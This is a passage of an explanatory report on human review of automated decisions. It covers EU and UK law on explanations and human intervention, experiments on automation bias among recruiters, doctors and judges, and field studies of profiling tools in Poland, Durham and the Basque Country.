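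Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the listed high-risk uses if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a family would have it whether an official spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes on the file. This corrects much of the GDPR's weakness on explanations.

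Article 86 does not entitle the family to a second decision, however. The AI Act also lets them complain to a supervisory authority, which can investigate whether the office broke the Act, but it gives them no general right to have a person reconsider the case. For that they need Article 22, national appeal rules or a law for their sector, such as the EU's directive on platform work for people who find jobs through apps.

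### Why the AI Act's duties start late

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement (a 16-month delay), and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices (a 12-month delay).

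The main reason was that the harmonised standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without them, companies would have had to prove that they met broad requirements such as "effectively overseen" before anyone had agreed how to measure this. Industry and member states both complained, fairly in the case of companies that have to design products.

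The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor were concerned about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Their objection is strongest for duties that do not depend on engineering. A benefits office does not need a technical standard to choose competent reviewers, give them enough time or tell families that it uses a scoring system. The EU could have postponed the design requirements and let those duties begin on time.

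The family may have to wait even longer. Cooley lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that date applied to systems on the market before the high-risk rules began, and it probably still does. An office that buys its scoring software in 2027 could then use it for about three years before most of the duties apply, unless the provider significantly changes the design. Private deployers of older systems have no such deadline, so providers have a reason to release their products before December 2027.

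The family would be unwise to count on the right to an explanation before the new date. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of the Act. Someone could still argue that the right already applies, because it is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties.

The same regulation also weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, that required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. According to Cooley, the new wording has the Commission and member states support and facilitate this learning, which reduces what each organisation must be able to prove. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems.

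### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 has been in force since 2018, so it is the family's main protection while the AI Act's duties are on hold. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing it too, in a second Digital Omnibus that covers data protection. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken existing protections.

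The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. This change may matter less than it seems, because the Court of Justice had already read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and "only where" still prohibits all other solely automated decisions. The right to human intervention in contract and consent cases would remain.

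The more important change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". If an online lender's staff could assess an application in a day, automation is convenient but not necessary on a strict reading of the present article. Under the Commission's wording, the staff's ability to do the work would no longer count against automation. The lender should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but would not have to compare them with a human decision.

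The digital rights network EDRi opposed this. Its policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warned that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation can become lawful simply because the business model relies on it. A lender that employs no loan officers would then have the strongest case that it needs automated decisions. The Commission would reply that the present wording leaves honest lenders unsure whether an instant online decision is legal, which is also true.

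The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to EU legislation. In the Council, the member states' governments negotiate under a presidency that changes every six months. In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency removed the rewrite from its draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion and recommended against reopening the subject.

The presidency reopened the issue within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a compromise that several governments had asked for. Article 22 would still be framed as a right and structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the preamble would explain that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could have been made without relying solely on automation. This moves the Commission's main change from the article to the preamble,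 where courts would still take it into account.

Ireland took over the presidency in July, and on 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It is uncertain whether this position keeps the April compromise on Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) focus on other parts of the package, such as cookies, security incident reporting and the definition of personal data.

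The Council's position is not law, so the old Article 22 applies until negotiations end. The Paypers, citing the privacy organisation noyb, reported that Parliament had not yet adopted a position when the governments agreed on theirs. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left wanted to keep the existing ones. Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected negotiations to continue into 2027.

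The outcome matters more to borrowers, insurance customers and job applicants than to the family, who have no contract with the benefits office. The family's case depends mostly on what counts as human involvement, and neither the Commission's wording nor the April compromise would settle that.

### Britain reverses the default

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow such decisions if the organisation has a valid ground for using the data and offers certain safeguards.

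The old approach still applies to especially sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may not base a significant automated decision even partly on such data without explicit consent or a sufficiently important public interest combined with a contractual or legal ground. This stricter rule applies to the office if the family's score takes account of a child's disability. If the score uses only addresses, earnings and rent, the office may let the software stop the payments without any official being involved. British law was already fairly permissive in this area, since the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions that would otherwise fall to an official.

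The safeguards apply after the decision, when the office must tell the family about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike the European right to human intervention, these safeguards also cover automated decisions that a law authorises. A British family whose benefit the software stops therefore has a definite right under data protection law to reach a person, while a family elsewhere in Europe may have to look for that right in national legislation. But the British family may have no rent money while they wait for an answer.

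The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a standard European regulators had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A high fraud score that a reviewer confirms in twenty seconds looks like a clear case. But the act does not say how much a reviewer must do, and it lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether a certain kind of involvement, such as a quick confirmation, counts as meaningful.

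For now the details come mainly from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its established guidance on AI requires reviewers to take an active part in the decision. They need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh that recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The official in the family's case did none of this. In 2026 the regulator consulted on draft guidance for the new articles. The draft is not binding, and even a final version would give only the regulator's interpretation of the act, so a court could still decide differently.

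As with Article 22, the office can try to avoid these safeguards by arguing that a person was involved, although families can still use ordinary benefit appeals. If an office adds a hurried official to an automated process, families could have fewer rights than if it had added nobody, at least until someone proves that the official's involvement was not meaningful.

### The case for flexible rules

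Defenders of these laws would say that the vague wording is partly deliberate, because the AI Act applies to exam marking, border checks and medical devices, and no single instruction to reviewers would suit them all. A legal minimum of ten minutes for every benefit decision, for example, would be too long for correcting a misspelt name and too short for a disputed fraud allegation, and an official could wait out the time without reviewing the case. A general duty lets regulators examine what the reviewer actually did, and courts can refine it, as the SCHUFA ruling shows.

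Companies add that unclear and overlapping obligations also do harm. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, technology and medical device associations argue that contradictory digital rules create unnecessary expense and hamper innovation. If compliance is hard to demonstrate, careful providers may stay out of the market while careless ones sell their products anyway. On this view, it is reasonable to wait 16 months for standards that companies can follow.

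This is a good argument for flexible wording in the design rules and a fair one for postponing them, but it is less convincing for the deployer's duties. A standard for Article 14 can specify what a reviewer's screen should display, but it will not determine how many officials a benefits office hires. Courts can make broad wording more precise only when someone sues, and a family behind on rent is badly placed to do so. Legislators could require the office to set and publish its own minimum review times for different kinds of case, so that the family would know what minimum applied to theirs.

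The defence also applies only to existing rules, since courts and standards bodies can clarify a vague rule but can do little about a missing one. The gaps below therefore fall into three groups.

| Gap | Kind | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum review time or maximum caseload for reviewers | Missing | Legislators, or deployers themselves |
| No general right in the AI Act to have a person reconsider a decision | Missing | EU or national legislators |
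| No express GDPR right to human intervention when a law authorises the automated decision | Missing at EU level | National legislators, who must provide safeguards |
| No Article 27 assessment for most private employers | Missing | EU legislators |
| No coverage of exclusively military or national security uses in the AI Act | Missing | National governments and international agreements |
| How much reliance on a score counts as "draws strongly" | Vague | Courts |
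| What "necessary support" for an overseer includes | Vague | Regulators and courts |
| What Britain counts as "meaningful human involvement" | Vague | The regulator, ministers and courts |
| When an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract | Vague | Courts, or the negotiators of the second Digital Omnibus |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for listed high-risk uses | Not in force until 2 December 2027 | EU legislators, by not postponing them again |
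| The same duties for older public-sector systems | Probably not in force until 2 August 2030 | Public authorities, by complying early |

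## Experiments on people who check automated advice

The laws described above rely on a reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. Experiments can test whether people notice, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can compare people who received them with people who did not.

### Fair and unfair advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned more if the choice was good.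 About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two programs. The "generic" program took account of gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The "fair" program ignored both characteristics.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning did not change how often they followed the advice. The professionals did not follow either program closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

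The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair program and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

The centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support this. Gaudeul and colleagues call the behaviour algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a program's advice, because the professionals overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences, so this was not a case of people obeying a machine. Most of them would have earned more by following either program every time. They could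 reject the advice and knew what was wrong with it, so fitting intentions was the most clearly missing of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and the professionals judged strangers by six characteristics in a table. They never learned how their choices had turned out. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers from the group said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. That reluctance would probably be stronger in a real office.

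HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely. Researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five job candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, and names and club memberships signalled their race. Participants chose first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices came to resemble the suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

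Reviewers may also treat a mistake differently if they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, telling some that a person had set the score and others that AI had. When the score was too harsh, which is when a student most needs a reviewer, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the right mark if they believed the score came from AI. There was no clear difference when the score was too lenient.

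### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a supposed AI system suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

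The EDPS cites this study as a reason to show radiologists how confident the software is and to train them in its strengths and weaknesses. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors who already had such training. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

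*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over six cases, and the flawed-advice group received correct recommendations in three of them. If those three did no harm, the gap in the other three would be about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

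Neither the mammography figures nor this trial compares wrong advice with no advice, so part of the gap may come from doctors not having a correct answer to copy. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals did worse with wrong AI advice than with none.

The evidence that explanations from the software help people check its advice is poor, although the AI Act's requirement of interpretable output implies that they do. In 2021 Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short cases. Recommendations from a machine-learning system did not significantly improve their choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, they chose worse than without any recommendation. *AI Consilium*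 (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not fix this.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists performed with several forms of explanation. The radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, according to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors are used to, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

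Citations can mislead in the same way, even when the reviewer checks them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

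### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can also reverse correct recommendations, so the number of errors they catch does not show whether they reduce errors overall. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors, but they also reverse 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19. After paying for 1,000 reviews, the office has 49 errors instead of 50.

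In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and put right, and *r* the share of correct ones that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *p* > *r* × (1 − *p*).

When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, there are 19 correct ones for every wrong one. To correct more errors than they introduce, reviewers must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The table shows results for different rates.

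| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 40% | 4% | 68 |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 26 |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 78 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 136 |

Nevada's contract for benefit appeals allows 100 wrong drafts in 1,000. At that rate, these reviewers are useful because they remove a net 22 errors. If a later version of the software made only 10 mistakes in 1,000, the same people working just as carefully would more than double the number of errors. In practice, they would probably reverse fewer drafts and catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

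Chanda and colleagues' counts allow this calculation for real reviewers. Of the 736 answers that physicians received from the software, 92 were wrong, and the physicians corrected 31 of them, or 34 per cent. The other 644 were right, but the physicians still gave a wrong answer in 67 of those cases, or 10 per cent, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. The software's help reduced the physicians' errors from 215 to 128, but the software alone made 92, so the physicians' review made its answers less accurate overall.

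These were exam questions, with no patient present to mention a symptom missing from the text. A reviewer with information the software lacks can do much better than the one in this calculation. The physicians also faced an unusually high rate of wrong answers, about one in eight. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for examining lung tissue in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. With software that accurate, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors help only if they reverse fewer than about 0.9 per cent of the correct results.

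Counting errors also treats them as equal. If the 20 errors that reviewers catch would each have left a family without rent money, and the 19 they add are small overpayments, the review is worth having even though the total barely changes. Reviewers can also catch small errors and add serious ones, so an office needs to know which mistakes its reviewers catch as well as how many.

It may also do better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the software could pick out 100 doubtful recommendations in the first example, containing 35 of the 50 errors. Reviewers with the same rates would remove 14 errors and add about one. That would leave 37 errors and take a tenth of the work. But this relies on software to identify its own doubtful cases. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not pass the case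 to a person.

### People and software compared with software alone

The physicians in Chanda's study fit a wider pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the two together tended to beat both, perhaps because people who know a subject well can tell which advice to ignore.

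Trials with language models have mostly found the same. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and left others with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 did score higher than those without, but took longer.

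That model is now old, but better ones have not removed the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for real cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better with AI, but still scored below those of leading models alone. One reason, according to the chat transcripts, is that the physicians left out many appropriate steps the AI had suggested. With every suggestion included, the plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI, so each evidently supplied steps that the other had missed.

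A program scored the plans in this study, and it counted a step as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. Some apparent omissions may therefore reflect how physicians write. But the program's scores agreed closely with those of physicians who scored plans by hand, so writing style is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Wu and colleagues also had AI models check each other's plans. This helped when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, presumably because models from different companies make different mistakes. A weak final reviewer, whether AI or human, could make the result worse. An office that only wants fewer errors can therefore use AI review instead of human review, at least for tasks with a reliable answer key.

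### Judges and risk scores

Courts began using risk scores long before language models. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how likely defendants were to break the conditions of their release before trial. Participants predicted less accurately than an algorithm's risk score, even when they could see the score, and they misjudged both its accuracy and their own. Seeing the score also raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not decide whether anyone was jailed.

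Kosuke Imai and colleagues evaluated the Public Safety Assessment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score rates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, using age and nine facts about criminal history but not race or gender. From mid-2017 to 2019, the court gave judges the score in some cases and withheld it in others, depending on whether a digit in the case number was even. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and following its recommendations without a judge would have made those decisions less accurate.

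This is the opposite of what happened in the medical trials, and a reason not to assume that people always judge worse than the system they check. The judges could read the police affidavit and hear a defence lawyer describe the defendant's family or job, none of which goes into the score. A simple points system is also easier to outperform than a current language model. The trial is limited because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, and because one county may not be typical.

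*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run with Pakistan's judiciary, of a tool that helps judges research and write. The trial randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. One got an assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, another got AI with general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that access with suitable training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

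That is a real benefit for someone who has waited years for a judgment. But the trial compared judges' output with and without the tool, and the overall quality of judgments doesn't show how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught. Average quality could stay the same if judges missed some errors introduced by the tool but avoided some they would have made without it.

### What has helped reviewers

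Researchers have tried several ways to help people spot wrong advice, including having them reach their own view first. In two experiments with simulated criminal cases, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people received it before making their own judgment. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think before seeing the AI's answer or wait for it. Participants liked these designs less than the ones that were less effective, which suggests that staff in a busy office would be tempted to switch them off.

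Judging a case before seeing the software's advice does not fully protect people from its errors. Chanda's physicians wrote down their own answers first. In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the software's was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician still abandoned the right answer. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either arrangement.

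There is less evidence on extra time. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people moved further from a wrong AI answer when they had longer to think, and proposed giving them more time where the AI was less confident. That would suit an office that does not have time for a long review of every case, though the study does not establish how many minutes a benefits file needs.

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. Because every doctor was trained, the trial could not measure how much worse untrained doctors would have done. In Pakistan's courts, targeted training made judges more likely to adopt and use the tool, which is a different aim from teaching them to doubt it. A short exercise may reduce bias in hiring. In the University of Washington experiment, bias dropped 13 per cent when participants first took a test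 of their unconscious associations.

The clearest measured gain comes from telling reviewers how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal and numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers gave both aids together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

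Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light, so the remedy is to have AI check AI and ask a person to act on any disagreement. It will fail if all the models make the same mistake, but when they disagree, asking a person to step in seems a reasonable use of their time.

None of these trials reports how a remedy affects both missed errors and wrong reversals in a real office. In the first example above, raising the share of errors caught from 40 to 50 per cent would leave 44 errors instead of 49, while halving the wrong reversals, from 2 to 1 per cent, would leave about 40. This suggests working on wrong reversals first. A course that teaches staff only to be suspicious could easily lead them to catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions.

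### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a working system should produce. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial, as was the advice on 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the mammography experiment. Such high error rates make the average harm look larger than it would be in a hospital where the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. They may also make participants more alert, since someone who sees three bad recommendations in an hour has more reason to be suspicious than someone who has seen none for months. A 75-minute session is also too short for participants to develop the learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues describe.

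Laboratory tasks also need a correct answer for researchers to score against. A biopsy can establish the correct reading of a mammogram, but whether a parent had a good enough reason for missing a benefits appointment may be a matter of judgment. In such cases, reviewers could be more useful than the experiments suggest, or they could disagree with each other, and scoring them against an answer key cannot show which is true.

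*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most experiments treat a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as fixed, although it may depend on how the experiment is designed. For example, a judge who sees a score in every second case might apply what they learn from it to the other cases, which would make the score look less influential than it is.

Finally, participants in a laboratory do not have to explain their decisions to a superior or the press. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared real bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm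 can cite its recommendation, a defence unavailable to a judge who overrode it. The experiments with exam questions and small payments leave out this reason to agree with the software, so they may underestimate how often officials will do so.

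## Observations of caseworkers, judges and doctors using deployed systems

Between 2014 and 2019, a program in Poland sorted people who registered as unemployed into three categories. Advisers at job centres could change the results, but changed only 0.58 per cent of them. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the advisers had supervisors to answer to and a queue of people waiting.

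### Three categories of job seeker in Poland

The program used 24 questions to estimate how far people were from the labour market and how ready they were to work, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. The adviser filled in the other 16 during an interview.

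A person's category decided what help they could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2 per cent of job seekers were in the first category, for people likely to find work quickly, who could still apply for money to start a business. Another 65 per cent were in the second, which gave access to the widest range of help. The remaining 33 per cent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. They could not use the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them. Job seekers could not appeal against their category.

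About half of the advisers changed a result at least once. But they changed only 0.58 per cent of results overall, or one or two in an average caseload of 234 unemployed people. Each change required a written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. Advisers also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

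Advisers had little time to form a view of their own. In one short-staffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. By 2015, 69 per cent of interviews nationally lasted four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. The ministry's training material told advisers that they could change a result if a person's attitude did not match their answers. This taught advisers to look for dishonest applicants rather than mistakes by the program.

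A successful override might not have helped much either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that in 2011 fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme. Moving someone from the third category to the second let them apply for help, but the office often could not afford to provide it.

The figure of 0.58 per cent also leaves out much of what advisers did. The 22 possible answers to an interview question about what made it hard for the person to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, some advisers ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills". Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third category whatever the score. The job seeker could not see the list of answers or correct the adviser's choice. Sztandar-Sztanderska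 and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that advisers were critical of the algorithm but worked around it without openly correcting it. These workarounds did not necessarily help the job seeker, since a homeless person in the third category lost access to most programmes.

In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of Polish local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Yet their staff changed less than 1 per cent of its results, so acceptance of a result is poor evidence that they thought it was right. The system ended because the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected policy,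 organisation, professional norms and technology. The Polish case supports this argument, because even an adviser with no automation bias would have had only four minutes and would have had to fill in a form for every disagreement.

### Police forecasts in Durham

Durham police, in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether people in custody would reoffend within two years. People forecast as moderate risk, but not those forecast as high risk, could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared participants prosecution if they completed it.

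The EDPS treats HART as a classic case of automation bias and reports that officers frequently followed its recommendations, but gives no figure. The campaign group Fair Trials reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that 12,200 people were assessed, and notes that the force has not released data on how many of them it then charged or sent to Checkpoint. Without those numbers, nobody outside the force can tell how often officers followed HART.

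The force asked officers to record their own forecasts. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that officers chose "moderate" in 61.4 per cent of cases and agreed with HART in 55.5 per cent. Motherboard reported that, in at least one exercise, officers made these forecasts without seeing HART's. Agreement therefore does not mean that they deferred to it.

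The agreement is also weaker than it looks. According to Fair Trials' figures, HART rated about 54 per cent of cases moderate, 31 per cent low and 15 per cent high. If officers had picked "moderate" just as often but without regard to the individual, they would still have agreed with HART in roughly 39 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on how they divided the rest between low and high.

Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART's forecasts for people taken into custody in 2016 and 2017 were right in 53.8 per cent of cases and the officers' in 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials compares HART's result to flipping a coin, which is a little unfair because picking one of three categories at random would be right only a third of the time. But for every 1,000 cases, there were only 16 more in which HART alone was right than in which the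 officer alone was right. A supervisor could therefore infer very little from a disagreement about who was mistaken. HART's clearest advantage was in low-risk forecasts, 78.8 per cent of which were correct, compared with 66.5 per cent of the officers'.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force said that constantly refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources.

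### Partner violence in the Basque Country

Basque police score reports of partner violence using EPV-R, a scale with 20 questions on topics including weapons, threats and jealousy. Officers may raise the resulting risk level but never lower it. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who helped build the police's computer platform, told AlgorithmWatch for *Basque Country* that officers normally do raise it, though the force doesn't keep count.

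This rule lets an officer correct a score that understates the danger but not one that overstates it. That is reasonable when a missed danger can lead to a woman's death, although a man wrongly rated as dangerous may face undeserved restrictions. The rule also stops a tired or prejudiced officer from using an override to withdraw protection from someone who needs it.

The score then goes to a judge, who can disagree with it and sometimes has only an hour to decide. The judge sees no explanation of how the police reached it. Officers need to ask only 12 of the 20 questions, and the judge is not told how many they asked. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes a judge who tried repeatedly to find out what a score was based on and failed. He also pointed out that a defence lawyer can use a low score to argue against restricting the accused.

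García, who was an examining judge for 14 years, told AlgorithmWatch about a man who watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her doorbell at night. She and her daughter needed mental health treatment. The scale gives great weight to weapons and physical violence, so it rated the risk low. But García knew something important that the score did not reflect. He considered the risk high and used his power to grant a protection order.

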